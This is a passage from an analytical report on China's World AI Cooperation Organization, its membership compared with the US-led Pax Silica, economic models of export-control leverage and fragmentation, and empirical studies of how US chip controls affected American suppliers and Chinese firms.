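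Guey and colleagues also scored how complete each institution was, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. In June 2026 WAICO had one point out of five, and the Global Partnership had four. The July signing gave WAICO a charter and a list of founding members, and its agreement provides for a secretariat. But in August SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and there was no public budget showing who would pay for its work.

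The organisation was also not yet fully operating when China ratified the agreement. On 9 November, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of preparing it and bringing it into operation, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He counted 38 founding members, one more than at the end of July.

### China's offer

Xi announced several practical measures at the Shanghai conference on 17 July, the day after the signing:

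- 5,000 training places in AI for people from developing countries, over five years
- cooperation centres with BRICS, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the Arab League, the African Union and the main grouping of Latin American and Caribbean states
- access for 30 countries to an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather

The training programme provides only 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries it might serve. If China gave them all to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27. That could be enough to staff a government AI office in Togo, but would make little difference in Indonesia. The weather warnings may save lives at a modest cost, because one central system can serve many countries.

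None of these measures includes a fixed number of chips or guarantees access to future Chinese models. The American approvals for G42 and Humain, by contrast, covered up to 35,000 accelerators each. Huawei's shortage of chips makes a comparable Chinese offer difficult, so China has offered mainly what it can supply cheaply, such as training, software and advice.

Countries also do not have to join WAICO to benefit. China offered the training places to developing countries in general, and some of the regional centres will serve states that have not signed. Only 13 of the African Union's 55 members had joined WAICO by the end of July. Anyone can still download the open Chinese models. WAICO is a counter-coalition but not an exclusive club, because China withholds almost nothing from outsiders.

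That makes it easier to recruit members, but it also means China can demand little in return for admission. China's influence will come from members using its technology and from the people it trains. China could still become more selective later, for instance by making it easier for members to get licences for the models covered by its draft export controls.

### The members compared with Pax Silica

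Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups in August 2026. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* notes that no Western country signed in July. Of the 37 members at the end of that month, SESEC counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia).

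According to SESEC, a Chinese science exchange centre estimated that these countries had nearly half of the world's people. UN population figures suggest about 3.3 billion, or 40 per cent, with more than two-fifths of them in China. Pax Silica's signatories have at least 2.7 billion people, counting the whole EU, and more than half of them are in India.

The two groups differ far more in what they can produce:

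| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Size in November 2026 | 27 signatories, counting the EU | 38 founding members |
| Legal form | non-binding declaration | treaty, awaiting most ratifications |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | at least 75% (the US alone) | 15% (China alone) to 25% |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia and most other leading designers | Huawei, with under 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output |
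| Chipmaking inputs | all extreme ultraviolet machines, nearly all high-bandwidth memory | older lithography machines, a little high-bandwidth memory |
| Raw materials | nickel and some rare earths | over 90% of rare-earth refining, over half of nickel mining |

WAICO's members have at most 25 per cent of the computing power, because the United States has the other 75. Their share is probably close to China's 15 per cent, since many of the remaining machines are in Europe, Japan and the Gulf.

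WAICO's other members could not build a competitive AI industry without China, even if they pooled their resources. Malaysia packages chips and Brazil has rare-earth deposits, but neither makes advanced processors. If China restricted its exports of models or chips, the other members could do little to help one another.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have the money and electricity that most WAICO members lack, had not joined. Both were still waiting for most of the American chips they had been promised, so they had strong reason not to provoke Washington. They also did not need WAICO to use Chinese AI, since Saudi Aramco already ran DeepSeek's models in its own data centre.

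Israel faces a similar choice. Vaknin says WAICO may offer attractive access to infrastructure, models and research, but recommends that Israel stay out because the organisation is so new and membership could cause friction with the United States. Israel and several European states joined China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, but Vaknin argues that great-power rivalry was weaker then and that infrastructure finance is less sensitive than AI. The State Department's draft letter would also give Israel more to lose by joining WAICO than it had by joining the bank.

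### A rival bloc?

WAICO looks like a rival bloc in its origins and leadership. China proposed it while protesting American restrictions, and Guey and colleagues classify it as competitive regime creation, Morse and Keohane's term for founding a new body to challenge an old one. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that, according to a Chinese official who spoke privately, China plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly among developing countries.

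But members of a bloc usually have obligations to one another, and nothing in the published summaries of the WAICO agreement requires members to buy Chinese chips, refuse American ones or coordinate export controls. Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia signed the WAICO agreement after making their trade agreements with Washington. Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei joined despite territorial disputes with China in the South China Sea.

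Pressure to make the groups exclusive has so far come mainly from the United States. If the State Department sends its letter, some WAICO members might withdraw to protect their relations with Washington, and those that stayed would have fewer reasons to avoid closer ties with Beijing. The organisation could then become more of a bloc even if its agreement stayed the same.

### Votes at the United Nations and sales of Chinese technology

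Basu expects China to use WAICO to settle positions among its members and then present them together at the UN. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), likewise thinks WAICO could give China a permanent group of supporters at the UN.

WAICO's 38 founding members have about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, which limits what they can achieve there, and China could already assemble larger groups. In 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, and China and Zambia chair a group of friends on the subject that includes 80 countries and UN bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, so China does not need WAICO to outvote the United States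 in cases like that.

A coordinated group might matter more in smaller forums. Only a few dozen countries actively help write international AI standards, and many developing countries lack the specialists to send. If China trains those specialists on Chinese systems, they may later favour technical rules that suit Chinese suppliers. But once they have the expertise, they may also disagree with China. If WAICO members voted with China more often after joining than before, that would be evidence of coordination.

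The organisation's own plans give firmer support to the commercial reading. Matching buyers with suppliers is one of its three priorities, and China is the only member that can supply a wide range of advanced AI. Blablová suggests that governments could absorb Chinese standards through infrastructure and models rather than official documents. For example, a health ministry that builds its records system around Alibaba's Qwen will train its staff on that model and write software to fit it. Switching would then take time and money even if the model itself were free.

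However, Chinese models spread widely before WAICO existed. Six months before the signing, Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek had large market shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads of Qwen models worldwide. The organisation may speed up purchases by governments, which often want official agreements and training, but it did not create the demand. Blablová calls WAICO mostly a "container" for work that China already does with individual countries.

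### Whether exclusion drove states to join

If American controls had pushed countries into WAICO, states under those controls should have joined more often than others. For a rough comparison, the table uses the US Commerce Department's lists to sort the 193 UN members by how American rules on advanced chips treated them before November 2026, ignoring the cancelled worldwide quota.

| American restriction | States, approximately | In WAICO by the end of July | Share |
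|---|---|---|---|
| Under a US arms embargo | 23 | 9 | 39% |
| On the wider list for chip licences | 23 | 10 | 43% |
| On neither list | 147 | 18 | 12% |

The nine embargoed members are Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. The ten members on the wider list include Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Vietnam and Oman. States on either list were more than three times as likely to join as other states.

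That difference exaggerates the effect of the controls. The third row contains the United States and its rich allies, which would not have joined in any case. Excluding about 45 of them raises the share in that row to roughly 18 per cent. The American lists also include many governments that have bad relations with Washington or close ones with Beijing, and these might have joined a Chinese organisation even without chip controls. A licence requirement also has little effect on Laos or Tajikistan, which buy few advanced chips.

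The timing is also inconclusive. Li proposed WAICO before the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but most members decided to sign within weeks of the restriction. Blablová thinks the abrupt changes in American policy may have made China look like the more predictable partner. Yet the June directive restricted Britain and Japan as much as Kenya, and no comparable US ally turned to WAICO.

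Nearly half of the members faced neither type of restriction. This group includes 12 of the 13 African members, among them South Africa, Kenya and Lesotho. Most of these states lack money, reliable electricity and trained people, and lifting every American control would provide none of them. The development reading is the most convincing one for these states. Governments had also ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's AI dialogue in July.

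Members' public explanations are consistent with this, although governments rarely admit to joining an organisation to please a large trading partner. Российская газета, Russia's government newspaper, gave the purpose as technological cooperation and preventing a digital inequality that the AI race could worsen (*Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ*, 2026). The RCC, to which six founding members belong, wanted rules that also took account of countries still building their digital capacity.

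Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica a month earlier. Tokayev evidently did not see one membership as a reason to refuse the other, which is consistent with hedging.

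Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia signed the agreement in July. They may have gained another reason to value the organisation in November, when the United States began requiring licences to send them advanced chips. If they ratify the agreement quickly and then ask China for accelerators, that would be better evidence than their signatures that exclusion strengthens the counter-coalition.

### Rights and Chinese control

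Human rights groups worry more about what the organisation will teach its members than about who joined. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, argues in a CEIAS article that China promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own part of the digital world. In practice, he says, this shields state control of information from international human rights law. WAICO can have an effect without replacing existing bodies, because training officials and writing standards gradually change what governments regard as normal. Caster is especially concerned that Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, was among the first to sign.

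Chatham House argues that, in China, Xi's call to keep AI under human control effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A model trained to follow Chinese rules may still apply those rules when it is used abroad. Basu gives the example of a model that censors discussion of the right to protest wherever a customer runs it. Users can retrain an open model to remove some of this censorship, but a small ministry may not have the staff to find it.

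Chinese officials reply by emphasising development and equality among states. In a speech reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Xi said that AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country". Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation with developing countries, and invited more states to join. These replies address the complaint that China wants to keep AI's benefits for itself, but they don't answer the objection about censorship, because a government can share technology generously and still expect its partners to accept state control of information.

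Guterres gave the organisation a more valuable endorsement. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." His presence weakens the claim that China has simply bypassed the UN. But he was defending every country's right to take part in governing AI, and did not endorse China's domestic rules. His principle would also count against WAICO if one government came to direct it.

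WAICO's mixed membership makes a single political programme hard to impose. It includes Belarus and Myanmar as well as democracies such as Brazil, South Africa and Senegal, and Basu points out that many developing countries see value in both human rights safeguards and a strong state. Members that value safeguards could press for better standards. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, and that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter tests.

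The other members' influence will depend on the WAICO Council's voting rules and on who pays the staff. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China has enough votes to block major decisions. If WAICO gives each member one vote, the others could outvote China, though China would still have the headquarters and the technology most of them want to use. If votes depend on contributions, no other member is likely to pay enough to balance China's share.

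## Does exclusion add leverage or speed up rival blocs? Models and measurements

Economists gauge a club's leverage by comparing what access is worth to a state with what the state could manage without it, because membership figures are a poor measure of it.

### The value of access and the outside option

Let V be the value of access to a state and s the value of its outside option. The most a club can charge is then:

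leverage = V − s

If access is worth V = 100 and the outside option is worth s = 20, the club can obtain concessions worth up to 80. If the club shuts the state out and the state then funds a domestic chipmaker that raises s to 50, leverage falls to 50. But if AI has meanwhile become more useful and V has risen to 150, leverage grows to 100, even though the substitute is two and a half times as good as before.

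The answer therefore depends on whether V or s rises by more units, and percentages can mislead. Suppose V grows by 20 per cent a year and s by 60 per cent:

| Year | V | s | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 120 | 32 | 88 |
| 2 | 144 | 51 | 93 |
| 3 | 173 | 82 | 91 |
| 4 | 207 | 131 | 76 |
| 5 | 249 | 210 | 39 |

Leverage rises for two years, then falls to half its starting level by the fifth year, so an official who checked after two years would conclude that exclusion was working.

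A rival can also improve every year without reducing the club's leverage. At Nvidia's recent pace, a rival that stays three years behind always has chips about a quarter as fast. If value followed speed, leverage would double whenever V doubled. The rival would have to shorten its lag to reduce the club's leverage.

For many uses, value does not keep rising as models improve. A ministry that wants documents translated gains little from a better model once the translations are good, so its V stops rising while s catches up. But a bank that has to find its software flaws before attackers do always needs the latest model. The club can therefore lose its leverage over the ministry and keep it over the bank.

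The number of excluded states matters too. Suppose each additional country that buys the substitute raises its value to every buyer by 3, by sharing the design costs and helping to improve the software. With one excluded country s is 20, and with 11 it is 50. Excluding a twelfth would reduce the club's leverage over each of the other 11 by 3, or 33 in total, which may be more than the club could ever have obtained from the twelfth.

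This assumes that the supplier can serve everyone. Huawei cannot, so for now each new customer mostly makes the others wait longer for chips and lowers s for them, though the added revenue may fund more capacity later. Users of open models don't have to wait for supply, and each new user can improve the models for the rest.

V − s is also only an upper limit on concessions. The US government told the Gulf states what it wanted in return for access, but for years it refused to sell China the best accelerators on any terms. It therefore obtained no concessions from China for those chips, and V − s measured the harm to China instead.

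### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs with far more connections than the rest, which can let one state control access for many others. Liberal scholars had expected global trade to spread power around because trading partners depend on each other. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect").

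To use a hub as leverage, a government needs legal authority over it as well as agencies and laws for exercising that authority. Most international banks send payment instructions through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. The European Union had authority over SWIFT, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that it used this power only when all its members, prodded by the United States, agreed on sanctions. The US National Security Agency could read much foreign internet traffic because it crossed American networks, but the United States had no laws requiring its internet companies to cut other countries off. Oil has no comparable hub, since buyers can turn to many sellers.

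The chip industry fits this theory well, with TSMC and ASML as hubs. The rental rule of November 2026 adds a panopticon effect, because suppliers must find out who owns their customers. Open models have no hub once people have downloaded them.

Farrell and Newman expected targets to respond by isolating themselves, using hubs of their own against the coercer, or rebuilding the network. In 2019 they noted that the American ban on ZTE appeared to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. China has since isolated itself in chips and used its control of rare earths against the United States. But Farrell and Newman considered allies the greater danger to American power, because allies control important hubs or could build credible alternatives. States stay in a network only while leaving would be worse for them than staying. The theory does not predict how soon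 that will change.

### Why states protect themselves too much

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, built a mathematical model in which power is again the gap between access and the outside option. A dominant country, the hegemon, sells an input such as payment services, which becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. Each of the other countries has a home alternative, which improves as its own companies use it. Events then follow in order:

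1. Each government taxes or subsidises its companies' use of the hegemon's input and the home alternative.
2. The hegemon demands payments or other costly actions from foreign companies, and threatens to cut off any that refuse.
3. The companies accept or refuse, and production takes place.

The economists solve the model backwards, starting with the second step, in which the hegemon takes all of V − s and the target keeps only s, however large V is. A government that expects this coercion therefore gains nothing in the first step by making access more valuable, and has every reason to improve its alternative. In the simplest version of the model, every government even bans the hegemon's input.

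In the earlier example, a state with V = 100 and s = 20 pays 80 and keeps 20. If it spends 10 on a substitute that raises s to 45, the club can charge only 55. The state then keeps 45, or 35 after paying for the substitute. The investment is worthwhile for the state even if it never uses the substitute, but it leaves the state and the club 10 worse off combined.

The damage is greater when many states do this. Each country that leaves makes the shared input less useful to those that remain, so they have less to lose by leaving too. A government weighs its own security and ignores this effect on others. Clayton and colleagues call the result a "fragmentation doom loop". In the simplest version of their model, every country, including the hegemon, ends up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce another.

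A hegemon can gain by limiting its own demands. Suppose the club in the example credibly promises never to charge more than 60. The state would then keep 40 without a substitute, but only 35 if it built one (45 less the cost of 10), so it doesn't build. The club collects 60 instead of 55, and the state has 40 instead of 35. Any limit between 55 and 65 would leave both better off.

The promise has to be believable. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations such as the World Trade Organization can make it so, because rules that bind the strongest country give others a reason to depend on it. Pax Silica does little to bind the United States, as Singapore's new licence requirements showed. A government that sees such reversals has reason to invest in an alternative even if current American terms are generous.

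Small changes in market share can matter a great deal when one supplier controls nearly everything. For a country that imports all of an input, the formula of Clayton and colleagues makes the hegemon's power over that input proportional to:

−ln(1 − hegemon's share of imports) ÷ (σ − 1)

Here σ measures how easily buyers switch between foreign suppliers. Raising the hegemon's share from 85 to 95 per cent increases its power by 58 per cent, and adds more than five times as much power as raising the share from 45 to 55 per cent. A rival that increased its share of a country's accelerators from 5 to 15 per cent would cut the hegemon's power by more than a third. But the formula assumes that buyers can get more from the rival at an unchanged price, and nobody can do that with Huawei's chips in 2026.

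The model has only one hegemon. In AI, a state that wants to escape American pressure usually turns to China, which may make its own demands. The state therefore does not gain the full independence that a home alternative provides in the model. Competition between the two suppliers could also improve the terms each offers. Using 2019 trade data, the economists found that American power came largely from finance and Chinese power almost entirely from manufacturing.

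A hegemon can also choose whether to threaten companies or governments. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger observe in a later paper that a company deciding whether to give in considers only its own cost, which may be far below what the concession is worth to the hegemon. A Malaysian data centre might drop a Chinese customer to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, although the Malaysian government would have asked for something in return. A hegemon that coerces the government loses part of this advantage but can reach companies it cannot threaten directly. The November rule pressures companies, and the State Department's draft letter on WAICO would pressure governments.

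### The cost to the companies that sell

Most measurements of export controls use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change at affected companies − change at similar unaffected companies

The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the controls.

In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues applied it to American suppliers. They matched Chinese organisations on three US export control lists with a database of business relationships, and found 92 targets with 358 affected suppliers. They then compared those suppliers with similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

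The affected suppliers cut back more than the law required. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not targets, perhaps because they feared resale to the targets. They also formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new relationships in China, and did not replace the lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5 per cent more than market movements could explain, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion altogether. Revenue, profits and employment also fell, but investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

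The Chinese targets found new suppliers in China, and non-American companies that already supplied them earned more. Some of the business that American suppliers lost therefore went to companies in allied countries, such as ASML. The study does not measure whether the new suppliers' products were worse or more expensive. Its share-price data end in 2022, so they barely cover the controls on AI accelerators.

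*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the think tank ITIF, models who would gain if American chip companies lost the whole Chinese market at once. The American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion, EU companies $15 billion, Taiwanese companies $14 billion and Japanese companies $12 billion, but mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. These are forecasts for an extreme case, from a report that argues for fewer controls. If they are roughly right, China's best alternative to American suppliers for many kinds of chip is another member of the club, and the United States can worsen that alternative by persuading its allies to join the controls.

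Lost sales could also weaken American companies in the long run by leaving them less to spend on research. Andreas Schumacher tested this in *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He took the 30 companies in a leading chip-industry share index, all from the United States or allied countries, and used their statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. He then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

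| Controls | Research spending, affected companies | Research spending, others | Patent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | up about 30% | up about 30% | up 21% at affected companies and 12% at others |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | up 68% | up 27% | not yet published |

The controls almost certainly did not cause the difference of 41 percentage points in the second row. The US government restricted the chips and tools that AI data centres need most, just before an enormous boom for the companies that make them. Those companies might have raised research spending even more if they could have sold freely to China. Schumacher acknowledges this, and also that government subsidies began at about the same time. His sample includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out. His figures are good evidence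 that the controls did not cause an obvious collapse in research, but they cannot rule out a smaller loss.

### The effect on Chinese companies

The best evidence that exclusion stimulates Chinese innovation comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of goods that could help its military. A draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported goods from the other 59 categories with companies that had imported only from the 18 dropped categories.

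| Outcome at companies that had imported controlled goods | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the US | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

The increases began soon after the rule and grew over time, mostly at companies not owned by the state. The affected importers filed more patents on both the controlled technologies and unrelated ones, so they seem to have adapted in many ways besides copying the missing goods. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 361 per cent, but other applications did not increase significantly. The starting number was probably small, since the share of suppliers filing any such patent rose by only 4.4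 percentage points.

The comparison is unusually good, but officials did not choose the 18 products at random. They considered each product's military use, how much of it the United States exported, and whether other countries sold it. The Chinese government may have increased funding for the militarily important technologies even without the controls. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because Chinese local governments were subsidising applications in those years. Imports from all countries fell, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The controls increased Chinese effort, but the study cannot establish that the new products matched the American ones.

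*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 companies on the US Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. After a listing, revenue fell by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. The solvency ratio, which compares a company's own capital with its assets, did not change significantly, so listing did not usually push companies towards bankruptcy.

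The three economists work for MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and conclude that the Entity List is a valuable tool. Their sample could understate or overstate the list's effect. It covers about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese entries, because the others lacked enough financial data. A company also needed three years of accounts after its listing to be included, so any that closed quickly are missing. But Albertson and colleagues could not see whether owners had moved business into new companies that were not on the list, in which case part of the 58 per cent is business that continued under another name.

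Studies of how a listing affects patents have reached conflicting results. Albertson and colleagues cite several in which listed companies did more research and filed more patents. But some listed companies, mainly those that had worked with American inventors and then lost them, filed fewer and weaker patents. Companies that already had many patents suffered less. Exclusion seems most likely to stimulate research at companies that know enough to continue alone, a description that fits Huawei better than a typical listed company.

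AI researchers may have adapted too. Jin and colleagues found that after October 2022, Chinese researchers increased their output, relative to American researchers, of papers on saving computing power, including by compressing models and running them on small devices. Jin and colleagues' evidence on shared code, described earlier, is weaker than it looks because they guessed each programmer's country from the time of day. They counted all activity before about 6 p.m. on the database's clock as Chinese, a window that probably includes much of Europe's working day.

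### What would have happened without the controls

These studies compare companies, products or countries, but none can compare China with a China that faced no controls. The chip controls of October 2022 are especially hard to judge because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, and demand for AI chips soared worldwide. The Chinese government had also been funding a domestic chip industry since well before 2019.

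Defenders of the controls start from that earlier policy. If Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips, they argue, it would have pushed Nvidia out as soon as Chinese ones were good enough. Unrestricted sales would have delayed Nvidia's loss of the market, but Chinese companies would have used the time to train better models on American chips and to buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and make better chips of their own. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that the debate over chipmaking equipment too often leaves out the history of Chinese policy.

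In CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a defender of the controls makes a related point in a debate with Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the New York Fed study. The defender argues that lost sales matter less than how American companies stand against their competitors. The greater danger, on this view, is that other foreign suppliers help China reach the frontier, after which Chinese companies return to world markets and displace American products. This is a strong case for making controls multilateral, but it also implies that controls which allies do not join may produce the result they are meant to prevent.

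Critics reply that years of subsidies achieved little until the export controls gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls are causing "a more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious push toward semiconductor autonomy". Del Sozzo and colleagues add that export controls have seldom stopped a technology from spreading in the long run, and that a leader does better to keep innovating.

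Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, combines the New York Fed results with a study of controls between 2007 and 2019 and concludes that American pressure appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation. But the New York Fed study did not measure Chinese innovation, and controls on ordinary dual-use goods may work differently from controls on the machines that are hardest to copy.

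The two sides may be right about different parts of the supply chain. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on machines and memory limits what they can make. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC at least two years before it imposed broad controls on machines and memory, so Chinese suppliers had time to equip themselves while their market was growing. Restricting the machines first would have been a better way to slow substitution.

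Several observations could help to tell the two accounts apart:

| Observation | If the controls sped up substitution | If China would have done it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers' market share | rises faster after 2019 and 2022 | continues its earlier trend |
| Chinese goods that the US did not restrict | gain share more slowly than restricted ones | gain share about as fast |
| Chinese sales after the US allows exports again | fall as customers return to American chips | hold up because Beijing limits imports |

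The market shares support the critics, since Chinese accelerators gained most of their customers after 2022. But the AI boom and Beijing's orders to buy domestic chips came in the same years and could also explain the gains. Longer records would help separate these causes. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to the scientific papers they probably draw on, and tracks how much of that science came from the United States. If dependence on American science was already falling just as fast before 2018, the controls explain less of the decline, though the patent links don't show whether China can build the machines that use the science.

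Evidence from unrestricted goods is mixed. China came to dominate batteries and solar panels without a comparable American embargo, which suggests that its industrial policy can succeed by itself. But its C919 airliner still uses Western engines, despite years of state support for a Chinese one. Like jet engines, advanced chips depend on manufacturing skills that take decades to learn.

The H200 offer of 2025 comes closest to a test of what happens when access returns. Beijing kept most of the chips out, as the defenders would predict. But by then it had faced six years of American restrictions and several sudden reversals, so its choice is a poor guide to what it would have done in 2018. Chinese companies kept paying smugglers a premium for Nvidia's chips, and many would probably have gone back to Nvidia if their government had let them.

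The evidence that controls increased Chinese effort is much stronger than the evidence that they narrowed the gap. Research spending, patents and new supplier relationships measure effort, and Huawei's chips are still years behind Nvidia's. In the formula, s has risen, but for advanced chips V has probably risen by more.

For states other than China, the concessions a buyer must make to get a licence would be a more direct measure. If a buyer like G42 could get as many chips in 2028 without giving up its Chinese hardware, American leverage would probably have fallen. But Washington might also have relaxed its terms because it wanted the investment, so the comparison would need several buyers and a record of each side's opening demands, which governments rarely publish.
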